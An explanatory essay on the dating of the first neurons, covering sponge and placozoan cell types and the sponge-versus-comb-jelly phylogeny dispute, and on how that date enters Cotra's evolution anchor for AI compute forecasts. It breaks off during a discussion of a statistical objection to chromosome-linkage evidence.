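# When the first neurons evolved, and what the date does to estimates of evolution's total computation

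## What is the evolution anchor, and where does a start date enter it?

Neurons are cells that quickly carry electrical and chemical signals between parts of an animal's body. Nearly every familiar animal has them, from roundworms with about three hundred to humans with roughly 86 billion. They first evolved in the sea, in small soft-bodied animals that left few or no fossils, and biologists still disagree about when. The dates in use range from about 540 million to about a billion years ago.

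When the first neurons evolved is mostly a question for zoologists and palaeontologists, but the date is also an input to forecasts of artificial intelligence. One way to guess how much computing it might take to create an AI of human ability is to add up all the computing that animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Forecasters call this total the evolution anchor, and calculating it requires a start date. The best-known version is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution.

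### Why anyone would do this sum

So far as anyone knows, only natural selection has ever produced human intelligence, and it did so without a plan. Anson Ho's 2022 summary of Cotra's report for the research group Epoch AI describes evolution as a very big search over possible nervous systems and environments that eventually stumbled on the human brain. Engineers whose methods are at least as efficient as natural selection should reach the same result with no more computation than that search used. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) therefore describes evolution's total as a "soft upper bound" on the computation people would need.

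The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step by a computer, such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten, so 1e41 is a 1 followed by 41 zeros. They compare totals in orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

### The formula and its inputs

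Cotra's formula has two factors:

total computation = (time since the earliest neurons) × (neural compute rate)

The neural compute rate is the total FLOP/s of all nervous systems alive at a given time. To estimate it, Cotra started from nematodes, small roundworms abundant in soil and on the seabed. The best-studied species, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Cotra assumed that each nematode performs 10,000 FLOP/s, a little over one operation per synapse per second. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive at once range from 1e20 to 1e22. She used the middle value, 1e21, which gives a total of 1e25 FLOP/s.

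Large brains add little to the total. Seven billion humans at 1e15 FLOP/s each come to 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms, and for most of the past there were few humans or none. Cotra thought animals with tiny nervous systems had probably been about as numerous all along, so she treated the nematode as the average animal and held the rate at 1e25 FLOP/s from the first neurons to the present. Because the rate is constant, doubling the time since the start date doubles the total.

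She counted the elapsed time from the earliest nervous systems in human ancestry. Virtually all animals have neurons of some form, so she reasoned that these systems probably appeared around the time the animal kingdom split from the other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei). She took a figure of roughly 600 million years from TimeTree, an online database of such splits. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounded to 1e16. At 1e25 FLOP/s, the total is 1e41 FLOP.

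The rounding alone drops nearly a factor of two, about the same as the difference between start dates of 540 million and a billion years ago. Cotra was also loose about the duration, writing of "~1 billion years of evolutionary history" a few lines after giving 600 million. Ahuja and Schmidt give her input as a billion years but still convert it to 1e16 seconds, which is about 320 million years. These discrepancies matter little in an estimate whose worm count alone is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, but they do mean that the 600 million years shouldn't be mistaken for a finding about neurons.

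Biologists could dispute almost every part of this reasoning. Virtually all animal *species* have neurons, but sponges do not, and the age of neurons has to be inferred from where the animals without them sit on the family tree, not from how common neurons are today. The reasoning also assumes that neurons evolved only once. If one group of animals evolved its neurons separately, the first neurons in human ancestry may have a different date from the first neurons in any animal. Cotra's wording about time fits the date for human ancestry, while a compute rate that includes every living nervous system better fits the date for any animal.

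Animals may have existed for a long time before neurons evolved, and estimating how long requires deciding which cells count as neurons. The figure of 600 million years must also be consistent with fossils and with molecular clocks, which use genetic differences between species to estimate when they split.

### How much weight the anchor carries

Cotra used six anchors, the largest of which was evolution's total computation. For each anchor, she used a biological quantity to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and she assigned a probability that it was the right guide. Three of the anchors concern a neural network with roughly as much computing power as the brain. They differ in "horizon", which is how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

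| Anchor | Biological guide | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing by one human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's computing power; feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's computing power; as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's computing power; feedback within hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
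| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's computing power; feedback over months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that even evolution's total would fall short. Cotra could see a case for raising that to 25%, but not to 50%. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training took about 1e23 FLOP. At 1e25 FLOP/s, the world's nervous systems perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If machine learning were as wasteful as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. She also thought that natural populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, because ecology sets their size, and that survival in the wild is a noisy test of intelligence.

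Other considerations raise the figure. Cotra conceded that a full account might have to include the precursors of true neurons. Nervous systems also evolved in an environment of weather, prey and predators, and engineers rerunning evolution would have to simulate some of it. Among the criticisms that Ahuja and Schmidt collected, estimates of this extra computation vary enormously. Nuño Sempere's, around 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP, is negligible next to 1e41, whereas one blogger's molecular simulation of the whole Earth would take 1e60. Ege Erdil raised the possibility that Earth's history was an unusually short route to intelligence, since people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Erdil allowed up to six orders of magnitude for this. A factor of two in the start date is small next to any of these, except Sempere's estimate.

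How has the framework fared? The blogger Scott Alexander went back to it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He judged that its premises had held up well, above all the premise that progress would come from more computation, but that its headline date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. He put most of the error down to algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers learn to get the same result from less computation. Cotra had assumed something like 30% a year, and the real figure was nearer 200%. The choice of anchors mattered little by comparison. If one keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, Alexander found, the forecast barely moves. (He gives the evolution anchor as 1e45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 1e41.)

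Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that the method was fundamentally flawed, and Alexander grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect something sooner than 2050. Cold Takes, a blog sympathetic to the method, also conceded that the method "acts as if" developers will build AI in one particular way, which they almost certainly will not.

Forecasters now have more direct evidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated the computation needed to automate programming from how long a task AI systems can complete, how much they speed up programmers, and how much revenue AI companies earn. In November, after evidence that AI was already accelerating AI research, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.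 The same month, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. The date of the first neurons is as uncertain as it was in 2020, but on such forecasts the evolution anchor is at most a distant outer limit, and changing its start date would change hardly anyone's expectations.

### The five lineages of living animals

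Zoologists sort living animals into five main lineages, and three of the five have neurons.

| Lineage | Living members | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sponges | Filter feeders that live fixed to the seabed or a lake floor | None |
| Comb jellies (ctenophores) | Gelatinous sea animals such as the sea gooseberry | Yes |
| Placozoans | Flat sea animals a few millimetres across at most | None |
| Cnidarians | Jellyfish, sea anemones, corals, hydras | Yes |
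| Bilaterians | Worms, insects, molluscs, starfish, vertebrates | Yes |

Comb jellies look like jellyfish but belong to a different group of animals. They swim by beating rows of cilia, tiny hair-like projections fused into visible combs, while jellyfish swim by squeezing their bells. Both have nerve nets, in which neurons spread through much of the body without gathering into a brain. One of the main disputes about the start date is whether the two nets have a common origin.

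Sponges and placozoans have no neurons or muscles. A sponge can slowly contract its whole body, and its cells signal to one another with chemicals and waves of calcium. Placozoans glide over surfaces on their cilia and digest the algae beneath them.

Bilaterians are animals that have a left and a right side, or whose ancestors did (an adult starfish has five-fold symmetry, but its larva has two sides). Most have a nerve cord or a brain. They account for more than a million named species, compared with some tens of thousands for the other four lineages combined. Cotra's "virtually all animals" is fair as a count of species, but it reflects the success of one lineage. If these species all descend from a single ancestor with neurons, the count would be the same whether that ancestor lived near the beginning of animal history or well into it.

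### How to read the family tree

A family tree of species records how lineages split. When one lineage divides into two, biologists call the resulting pair sister groups. Cnidarians and bilaterians are sister groups, so each is the other's closest relative among the five lineages. Sister groups are the same age because they begin at the same split. When biologists say that a group "branched off first", they mean that its sister group contains all the other animals. They do not mean that its living members are ancestors of the rest or have stayed unchanged, since a modern sponge has had as long to evolve as a modern human.

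We can estimate the age of neurons from which animals have them and the order in which those animals' lineages split. Cnidarians and bilaterians both have neurons, and most biologists think these are homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor. If so, neurons are at least as old as the split between the two groups. Comb jellies split from the human lineage earlier than cnidarians did, so if their neurons are also homologous with ours, the first neurons are older still. If comb jellies evolved neurons separately, theirs don't help us date when our own ancestors acquired them. The order in which comb jellies and sponges branched off also matters, because if a very early ancestor had neurons, some of its descendants must have lost them.

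The distinction between a crown group and its stem also bears directly on Cotra's inference. A crown group consists of the last common ancestor of all living members of a group and all of that ancestor's descendants. The animal crown group therefore begins with the last common ancestor of sponges, comb jellies, placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians. The animal stem is the long stretch before that ancestor, after the animal lineage had split from its closest living relatives, the single-celled choanoflagellates. Extinct side branches from that stretch belong to the stem rather than the crown.

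"The age of animals" can mean either the age of the split from choanoflagellates or the later age of the crown. Cotra refers to the animal kingdom diverging from other eukaryotes, which suggests the earlier event. Neurons could have arisen along the stem between the split and the crown, at the beginning of the crown, or later within it. No living animal preserves direct evidence of what happened along the stem.

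### The geological periods

The proposed start dates span four geological periods, dated here in Ma (million years ago). The Tonian runs from 1,000 to about 720 Ma. The Cryogenian, from about 720 to 635 Ma, is named for glaciations so severe that ice reached the tropics. In the Ediacaran, from 635 to 539 Ma, large soft-bodied organisms left impressions on the sea floor, and some of them are generally accepted as animals. In the Cambrian, from 539 to roughly 485 Ma, fossils of animals with shells, limbs and eyes become common.

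A start date of 540 Ma falls almost exactly on the boundary between the Ediacaran and the Cambrian. Cotra's 600 Ma falls within the Ediacaran. A start date of a billion years ago falls at the beginning of the Tonian, about 400 million years before the earliest fossil that most palaeontologists accept as an animal.

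## What counts as a neuron?

The date of the first neurons depends partly on which cells count as neurons. Zoologists say placozoans have no neurons, but they do have cells that release chemical messengers with much of the machinery that neurons use. If those cells counted, the first neurons would be at least as old as the placozoan lineage, which Najle, Grau-Bové and colleagues (2023), in *Stepwise emergence of the neuronal gene expression program in early animal evolution*, put at 750 to 800 Ma. Moroz and Romanova (2022), in *Alternative neural systems*, require a neuron to have synapses and place the origin and rise of complex neurons at about 570 to 530 Ma. The gap comes partly from disagreement about how to date such old events and partly from the different definitions.

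In the textbook description, a neuron sends an electrical impulse down a long projection. At the far end, the impulse triggers the release of a chemical messenger, which crosses a synapse to a particular target cell. Electrical impulses, long projections and chemical messengers all occur in cells that hardly anyone calls neurons, but synapses come much closer to being exclusive to neurons.

### The usual marks of a neuron

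The electrical impulse is an action potential, a brief spike in the voltage across a cell's membrane that renews itself as it travels. *From damage response to action potentials* (2016) reports action potentials in the escape responses of single-celled organisms, in fungal threads and in the vascular tissue of land plants. Some animals without neurons have them too. When too much sediment enters a glass sponge, an impulse runs through a continuous tissue of fused cells and stops the beating of the cells that drive the feeding current, according to *Physiology and Evolution of Voltage-Gated Calcium Channels in Early Diverging Animal Phyla* (2016). Most other sponges seem to have no action potentials. *Conserved biophysical features of the CaV2 presynaptic Ca2+ channel homologue* (2020) describes recordings of action potentials in placozoans, both from whole animals and from isolated crystal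 cells, which help the animals respond to gravity.

Projections don't distinguish neurons from other cells either. Placozoans have fibre cells with long, thin extensions, and the larvae of one sponge species have sensory cells with extensions like those of neurons. Moroz and Romanova point out that many secretory cells outside nervous systems also have projections.

Chemical signalling between cells is even more common. A freshwater sponge can "sneeze", expanding and then contracting its whole body to expel unwanted particles. *Amino acids integrate behaviors in nerveless placozoans* (2023) describes experiments in which glutamate triggered the sneeze and GABA suppressed it. Both are neurotransmitters in the human brain, where glutamate mostly excites neurons and GABA mostly inhibits them. Neurons differ in that they target their signals. A messenger released at a synapse acts mainly on one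 particular cell, while one released into the surrounding tissue acts on any cell with the right receptor.

At a chemical synapse, the sending cell holds small packets of chemical messenger, called vesicles, just inside its membrane. Across a narrow gap, a scaffold of proteins holds receptors in place on the receiving cell. Nobody has found such a structure in a sponge or a placozoan, but many of its proteins are older than animals. *Gastric pouches and the mucociliary sole* (Arendt, Benito-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) notes that single-celled choanoflagellates have Homer and Shank, two proteins that animals use in the receiving scaffold. Finding synaptic proteins is therefore not enough to show that an organism had synapses.

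Not all neurons form synapses. The bag cells of the sea slug *Aplysia* release their chemical messengers without classical synapses, and biologists still count them as part of the animal's nervous system.

### Definitions by function, ancestry and gene activity

Leonid Moroz, a neuroscientist at the University of Florida, defines neurons by what they do. He and Romanova describe them as secretory cells with distinct sending and receiving parts. These cells have synapses, combine many incoming signals, and transmit information beyond their immediate neighbours at a useful speed without affecting every cell on the way. Moroz and Romanova also include learning, although they concede nobody knows whether all living neurons can change with experience. They regard chemical synapses as the most important feature. Neurons like the bag cells still qualify because they belong to a system that has synapses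 elsewhere.

The definition is fairly easy to apply, because biologists can see synapses under an electron microscope. Some researchers want to extend the term "neuron" to plants, but this definition limits it to animals, which is one of the reasons Moroz and Romanova give for it.

A definition by ancestry would instead count a cell as a neuron only if it descended from the same ancestral cell type as the neurons of, say, bilaterians. This would rule out separately evolved neurons by definition, however neuron-like the cells were. Moroz argues that neurons evolved more than once, so a definition by function suits him, but someone who believes in a single origin can use it too because it is compatible with either view.

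One could also look for genes that all neurons switch on and other cells do not, but Moroz and Romanova say there are none. Many candidates have other uses, as *Tracing animal genomic evolution with the chromosomal-level assembly of the freshwater sponge* (2020) shows with the protein SNAP-25. In mammals, SNAP-25 helps vesicles release their contents at synapses, while its close relative SNAP-23 does this elsewhere on the cell surface. Organisms without nerves also have genes of this family, although researchers have sometimes taken them as a sign of neuronal machinery.

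About sixty years before Moroz and Romanova wrote, the zoologist George Mackie asked his colleague Adrian Horridge where to draw the line between nerve cells and other signal-conducting cells in comb jellies. Horridge compared the question to taking stones from a heap and asking when it stops being a heap. Any line will be somewhat arbitrary, but an estimate of past computation needs one, and it should fall where the computation being counted begins.

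### The neuroid cells of sponges

Geneticists who sequenced the first sponge genomes in the early 2000s found many genes that other animals use in neurons and muscles. To learn which cells use these genes, Musser and colleagues (*Profiling cellular diversity in sponges informs animal cell type and nervous system evolution*, 2021) studied the freshwater sponge *Spongilla lacustris*. They captured single cells in tiny droplets, as their laboratory, EMBL, describes in *What sponges can tell us about the evolution of the brain* (2021). They then sequenced each cell's RNA, the working copies of its active genes, and sorted the cells into 18 types by which genes were active.

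Genes for the sending side of a synapse were active in neuroid cells, which crawl around the sponge's digestive chambers. Genes for the receiving side were active in choanocytes, the cells that line the chambers, pump water and catch food. Quanta Magazine's *Sponge Genes Hint at the Origins of Neurons and Other Cells* reports that the team then made three-dimensional images that resolved details as small as 15 nanometres. The images showed that neuroid cells contained vesicles like those at the sending end of a neuron, and that their arms wrapped around the choanocytes' beating hairs. Science News' *Brainless sponges contain early echoes of a nervous system* adds that some hairs near neuroid cells were bent as though they had stopped moving. The team suspects that neuroid cells release glutamate to pause feeding while they clear out debris or bacteria. The team inferred this from the cells'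 positions and active genes, and did not observe a signal passing between them.

The contacts also seem to be temporary, and the sponge lacks genes for some of the ion channels (pores for charged particles) that produce action potentials. Musser thinks neuroid cells may be a precursor of the nervous system, at an intermediate stage before fast synapses. Other biologists were less sure. In Scientific American's *Sponge Cells Hint at Origins of Nervous System*, Linda Holland called the idea tantalising but "hardly definitive", and Sally Leys pointed out that many other organisms, including single-celled ones, have the same synaptic genes.

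Neuroid cells also switch on immune genes, so they may be closer to patrolling immune cells than to neurons. Moroz and Romanova think neuroid cells evolved within sponges, because their overall gene activity does not match that of any known neural cell. Neuroid cells are therefore weak evidence for an earlier start date. They still suggest that much of the machinery neurons rely on was in use before neurons evolved, unless sponges descend from animals that had neurons and lost them.

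### The peptide-releasing cells of placozoans

The case for counting the placozoan cells as neurons is stronger. Najle and colleagues sequenced RNA from more than 65,000 single cells from four kinds of placozoan, and found fourteen types of cell that release peptides (short chains of amino acids). These cells made up only 11% to 17% of each sample, but the fourteen types were two-thirds of all the body cell types. They control much of the animal's behaviour. Some of their peptides make it contract or let go of the surface, and others change the beating of its cilia.

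The team found that these cells have most of the known genes for the sending side of a synapse, along with the enzymes that neurons use to prepare their peptides. Each type had its own combination of regulatory genes, much as different neurons do in nematodes. The cells also develop somewhat like neurons. A signalling system called Notch limits neuron formation in many animals, and drugs that block it produce extra neurons in sea anemones. When Najle and colleagues gave two of these drugs to placozoans, the precursors of peptide-releasing cells became more common.

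The cells lack nearly everything that would make their signals fast and directed. They have no projections or synapses, and they switch on very few genes for ion channels. The team found no cell of any type in which the genes for the scaffold on the receiving side of a synapse were active together. However, a typical peptide-releasing type had 25 specific genes from the main family of receptors that detect peptides, compared with two in other placozoan cell types. The contrast in Scientific American's *Did Neurons Evolve Twice?*, that these cells only send signals while neurons send and receive them, therefore seems too sharp.

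Najle and colleagues used these similarities to reconstruct how animals assembled the set of genes active in neurons:

- Sponge neuroid cells or comb jelly neurons shared only 46 active genes with the neurons and peptide-releasing cells of the other lineages, and few of the 46 have specifically neuronal functions.
- The common ancestor of placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians added 162, many of them for releasing messengers.
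- The common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians added 55, for the receiving scaffold, projections and ion channels.
- The common ancestor of bilaterians added another 48.

On this account, true neurons appeared after placozoans branched off. But the method assumes that each gene joined the set only once, though more than one lineage could later lose it. If placozoans and cnidarians had independently started using the same gene this way, the method would wrongly assign that use to their common ancestor.

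The result also depends on where placozoans belong in the family tree. Najle and colleagues' analysis of 81 species placed them outside the group formed by cnidarians and bilaterians, but another recent study identified them as the sister group of cnidarians. If the second study is right, placozoans descend from the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians, which probably had neurons, and their peptide-releasing cells could be remnants of a nervous system.

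### From chemical signals or from contracting cells?

Biologists have two main accounts of what neurons evolved from. In the chemical-network account, which the neurobiologist Gáspár Jékely has developed most fully, they began as secretory cells. Arendt (2021), in *Elementary nervous systems*, describes the steps. An early animal had a sheet of cells with beating cilia, and each cell responded to its surroundings independently. Some cells then specialised in sensing and in releasing peptides, which diffused through the tissue and coordinated the other cells. Diffusion works poorly over long distances, so as animals evolved larger bodies, the secretory cells evolved longer projections. Synapses evolved where the projections overlapped, forming a nerve net.

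The placozoan findings fit this well, because placozoans have the peptides and the machinery to release them, without the projections or synapses. Arendt adds that in vertebrates, the motor neurons of the spinal cord resemble the hormone-secreting cells of the pancreas, both in how they release messengers and in the regulatory genes that specify them.

In the contractile-network account, neurons began as cells that could both contract and conduct electrical signals. The zoologists Carl Pantin and L. M. Passano developed this account in the mid-twentieth century from work on cnidarians. They proposed that some cells in a contracting sheet began to generate signals spontaneously and became neurons, while the cells that responded to those signals became muscle. Some jellyfish still have an arrangement much like the proposed starting point. The bell's muscle sheet conducts excitation itself,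 while a separate nerve net sets the rhythm and carries the signal quickly to all parts.

Gene activity supports this account too. In the sea anemone *Nematostella*, tentacle neurons use several of the same regulatory genes as the tentacle muscles they control. Neurons in the body's inner layer share a different set with the muscles there. Each group of neurons seems closer to its neighbouring muscles than to the other group of neurons. But cells can start using the same genes independently, so this evidence is only suggestive.

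Detlev Arendt, an evolutionary biologist at EMBL who also led the sponge project, thinks both accounts may be right. He reads the data as supporting at least two origins of nerve nets, in different parts of early animals' bodies, and told Scientific American that neurons might have two origins "even within one evolutionary lineage". Whether comb jellies evolved their own neurons is a separate question. If Arendt is right, our ancestors acquired neurons at least twice, possibly at different times, and counting would start from the earliest origin.

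### Which event does the formula need?

"The first neurons" could therefore refer to several events.

| Event | What appeared | Where it falls on the family tree |
|---|---|---|
| First synaptic proteins | Proteins that synapses would later use | Before animals |
| First neuron-like cell | A secretory cell with most of a neuron's sending machinery | No later than the common ancestor of placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians, if their versions are homologous |
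| First nerve net | Neurons connected by synapses across a tissue | Almost certainly no later than the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians |
| First centralised brain | Neurons gathered into a centre that processes signals | Perhaps within bilaterians, though biologists debate whether some cnidarians and comb jellies qualify |

Scholars of cognition divide the sequence in a similar way. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) adds a stage to an existing scheme that starts with networks of neurons, followed by centralised nervous systems. In the added stage, which comes before both, unspecialised cells coordinated their behaviour.

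The evolution anchor should start from the date of the first nerve net. Cotra's compute rate is a little over one operation per synapse per second, so the estimated computation is zero until synapses exist. The date of the first true neuron would probably work equally well. Arendt concludes that the first nervous system was likely a net and that specialised local circuits evolved later, so the first neuron and the first net may have appeared close together. Starting from the first brain would be too late, because it would leave out all the animals that had only nerve nets.

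Cotra acknowledged that a full account might include the precursors of neurons. Including them would move the start back at least to the peptide-releasing cells, but it would also require a new compute rate, because hers assigns no computation to a cell without synapses.

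## Which branched off first, comb jellies or sponges?

The age of the first nerve net depends partly on whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first. If comb jellies did, then either sponges lost their neurons or comb jellies evolved theirs separately. For most of the twentieth century, zoologists assumed that sponges branched off first, largely because sponges have no nerves, muscles or gut. Since 2008, some genetic studies have supported that order and others have put comb jellies first.

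### Why the order is so hard to recover

The only genetic changes that can show which lineage branched off first are the few that arose after the first split and before the second, because every later animal group could inherit them and the first group could not. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* (2026) reports that this interval may have lasted fewer than five million years, less time than has passed since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

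The lineages have since evolved separately for some 600 million years. If changes build up at a steady rate, those five million years account for less than 1% of the change along any one lineage, and later mutations at the same places in the genome have overwritten many of those early changes. So little evidence remains that small decisions about how to analyse the data can change which group appears to have branched off first.

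### How biologists build a tree from sequences

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. To build a tree, biologists take the same protein from many species and line up the chains so that each column holds the amino acids found at one position. They repeat this for hundreds of genes. They then choose a model of sequence change, which gives the probability that one amino acid will replace another along a branch of a given length. For each candidate tree, a computer calculates the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed columns if that tree and the model were correct. The biologists select the tree with the highest likelihood.

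A tree built only from animals doesn't show which branch split off first. To find out, biologists add outgroups, which are relatives from outside the animal kingdom such as choanoflagellates or fungi, and see where they attach. In most studies, placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians group together, so the animal tree has three main branches that meet at a point: sponges, comb jellies and all other animals. The dispute is over whether the outgroups attach to the sponge branch, which would mean sponges split off first, or to the comb jelly branch, which would mean comb jellies did.

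The outgroups and the comb jellies both have long branches. The outgroups separated from animals more than 800 million years ago, and a great deal of change separates living comb jellies from other animals. Two lineages that have both changed a lot will sometimes arrive at the same amino acid by coincidence. An analysis that underestimates how often this happens will count the coincidences as shared inheritance and join the two branches. Biologists call this error long-branch attraction, and here it would wrongly place comb jellies as the first animals to branch off.

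If a position in a protein could hold any of the twenty amino acids with equal probability, two heavily changed lineages would match there by coincidence about one time in twenty. But many positions can hold only a few amino acids, because others would stop the protein from working. If only two are possible and equally likely, the lineages would match about half the time. The simplest models use one set of amino acid frequencies for every position, so they underestimate how often these coincidences happen. More complex models sort positions into categories with different frequencies.

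Kapli and Telford (2020), in *Topology-dependent asymmetry in systematic errors affects phylogenetic placement of Ctenophora and Xenacoelomorpha*, measured how much this matters. They simulated protein evolution 100 times along each of the two trees, with amino acid frequencies that varied between positions, and then tried to recover the tree from the simulated data. Every analysis recovered the correct tree when comb jellies had branched off first. When sponges had branched off first, a simple model wrongly put comb jellies first in 98% of cases, and C60, a model with 60 categories, was still wrong in 12%.

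In these simulations, a comb-jelly-first result from the simple model is therefore very weak evidence, because the model produces it nearly as often when it is false as when it is true. C60 produces the same result about eight times as often when it is true as when it is false. A sponge-first result never appeared by mistake. Real proteins may vary in ways the simulations left out, and Kapli and Telford warn that even the best current models may not fully overcome long-branch attraction.

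### From 2008 to 2021

Casey Dunn, now at Yale University, led the first large genetic study of animal relationships to include comb jellies. The study covered 150 genes and 77 species, according to *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life* (Spang and Pisani, 2026). Dunn's team had expected sponges to be at the base of the tree, as usual, but found comb jellies there.

Pisani, Pett and colleagues (2015) published the best-known sponge-first reply, *Genomic data do not support comb jellies as the sister group*. They reanalysed data that others had used to put comb jellies first, using a more complex model called CAT, and found sponges first. They attributed the earlier result to overly simple models and poorly chosen outgroups. Distant outgroups such as fungi have longer branches, which should make long-branch attraction worse.

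Antonis Rokas of Vanderbilt University, Dunn and others then tried to find out why the studies disagreed. *Rooting the Animal Tree of Life* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) collected 136 analyses from 15 studies. Ten of the studies favoured comb jellies and five favoured sponges. All the sponge-first results came from analyses that used CAT and left out the more distant outgroups. Li and colleagues also reanalysed the published data with a single program, and none of the runs put sponges first, even when the model was C60 and the only outgroups were choanoflagellates.

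CAT and C60 both let amino acid frequencies vary between positions, but they gave different results, mainly because they used different numbers of categories. The number in CAT is not fixed in advance, and it averaged more than 600 in the simpler version of the model. When Li and colleagues limited CAT to 60 categories, the analysis placed comb jellies first. As they raised the limit, support moved to sponges, and for one data set the change came between 60 and 120 categories.

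Li and colleagues then tested whether the extra categories improved the model's predictions. They used cross-validation, which involves fitting a model to part of the data and measuring how well it predicts the rest. On two data sets, CAT with hundreds of categories predicted no better than CAT with 60. In both, the rarer half of the categories covered only about 3% of the positions. They concluded that nobody should prefer the narrow conditions that favour sponges.

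That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the worry about long branches. Cross-validation measures how well a model predicts an average position, but the order of the first two splits may depend on a few unusual positions. In their simulations, Kapli and Telford rechecked ten sponge-first data sets on which C60 had failed, and a version of CAT found the right tree for all ten.

Giacomelli, Rossi and colleagues (2022), who favor the sponge-first tree, also argue in *Resolving tricky nodes in the tree of life through amino acid recoding* that counting the models or studies on each side can't settle the matter, because most of the methods could share a bias. They prefer recoding, in which researchers merge the twenty amino acids into a few groups whose members readily replace one another, so that the analysis ignores the most common replacements. Analyses of recoded data almost always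 reject the comb-jelly-first tree, whichever outgroups they use.

Li and colleagues had already tested recoding on one data set by sorting the amino acids into six groups at random. Random groups should not correct any bias, yet they also moved support towards sponges. This suggests that recoding shifts support mainly by discarding information.

Sponge-first trees may also arise under a wider range of conditions than Li and colleagues thought. In *Improving Orthologous Signal and Model Fit in Datasets Addressing the Root of the Animal Phylogeny* (2023), researchers filtered five existing data sets to keep the more reliable genes. The result changed for two of the five, and sponge-first trees appeared without recoding and with various outgroups. Another approach ignores sequences and records only which gene families each species has. Using such data, *Exploring genome gene content and morphological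 analysis to test recalcitrant nodes in the animal phylogeny* (2023) reports strong support for sponges branching first. But lineages often lose genes, and a family missing from sponges may have been present in their ancestors.

### The evidence from chromosomes

Because sequences change so much over hundreds of millions of years, some biologists looked instead at which chromosome each gene is on, which changes more slowly. By one estimate, about 1% of an animal's genes move to another chromosome every 40 million years. In *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (2023), Schultz, Haddock and colleagues used groups of genes that have stayed on the same chromosome to work out which lineage split off first.

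Suppose an ancestor has ten blue genes on one chromosome and ten yellow genes on another. If the two chromosomes fuse end to end, a single break at the join can restore the original pair. But genes also change places within a chromosome, and after enough time the colours are so thoroughly mixed that no single break will separate them. If the twenty genes are in random order, the chance that all the blues lie on one side and all the yellows on the other is about 1 in 92,000. Real chromosomes carry hundreds of genes or more, so the chance is far smaller. Schultz's team used a similar comparison with two decks of cards, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Genetic Study Provides New Insights About One of the Earliest Points in Animal Evolution* (2023).

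Now suppose that sponges, jellyfish and scallops all have the blue and yellow genes mixed on one chromosome, while comb jellies have them on two. This alone doesn't show which group branched off first. The ancestor of all animals might have had the genes on two chromosomes, which later fused in an ancestor of every group except comb jellies. Or it might have had them on one, which later split in comb jellies. We can test these possibilities by looking at animals' single-celled relatives. If they also have the genes on two chromosomes, that is probably the original arrangement. The fusion would then be a change that sponges share with jellyfish and scallops but not with comb jellies, which would mean that comb jellies branched off first.

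Schultz and colleagues mapped the chromosomes of a comb jelly, two sponges and three single-celled relatives of animals, including a choanoflagellate and an amoeba called *Capsaspora*. They identified 31 groups of 5 to 29 genes that had probably been on the same chromosome in the last common ancestor of all animals. They then looked for pairs of groups that had fused in some animals but remained apart in others.

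They found seven fusions that sponges share with cnidarians and bilaterians but not with comb jellies. In four of the seven, the genes were also mixed in sponges. If sponges had branched off first, one would expect to find fusions that comb jellies share with cnidarians and bilaterians but not with sponges, and they found none. A sponge-first tree would also require either that the same chromosomes fused independently in two lineages, several times over, or that comb jellies unmixed their genes and returned exactly to the original arrangement. When the team shuffled the comb jelly's genes at random 100 million times, no shuffle produced a pattern as strong as the real one.

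Rokas, who had not worked on the study, told The New York Times (2023) that it "moves the needle" but that he had learned never to say the debate was over. Others were less cautious. For example, *The Chromosome-level Genome of the Ctenophore Mnemiopsis leidyi* (2025) calls the question settled.

### Copley's objection

The argument only works if the 31 groups are real. Over 800 million years genes scatter widely, and five genes could be on the same chromosome in four species by chance. To estimate how often this would happen, Schultz and colleagues shuffled the genes of all the species they were comparing. Copley (2025) argues in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies* that this shuffling made chance matches look far too rare.

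Copley, a biologist at the French marine station in Villefranche-sur-Mer, used a fake species to demonstrate the problem. He compared a sponge with a sea anemone, then added an exact copy of the anemone under another name. The copy contains no new information, so it should not make any shared group more convincing. But when he shuffled all three genomes independently, large matches arose by chance much less often, because a match had to appear in three independent shuffles instead of two. Sponge and jellyfish chromosomes are similar enough to cause the same problem.

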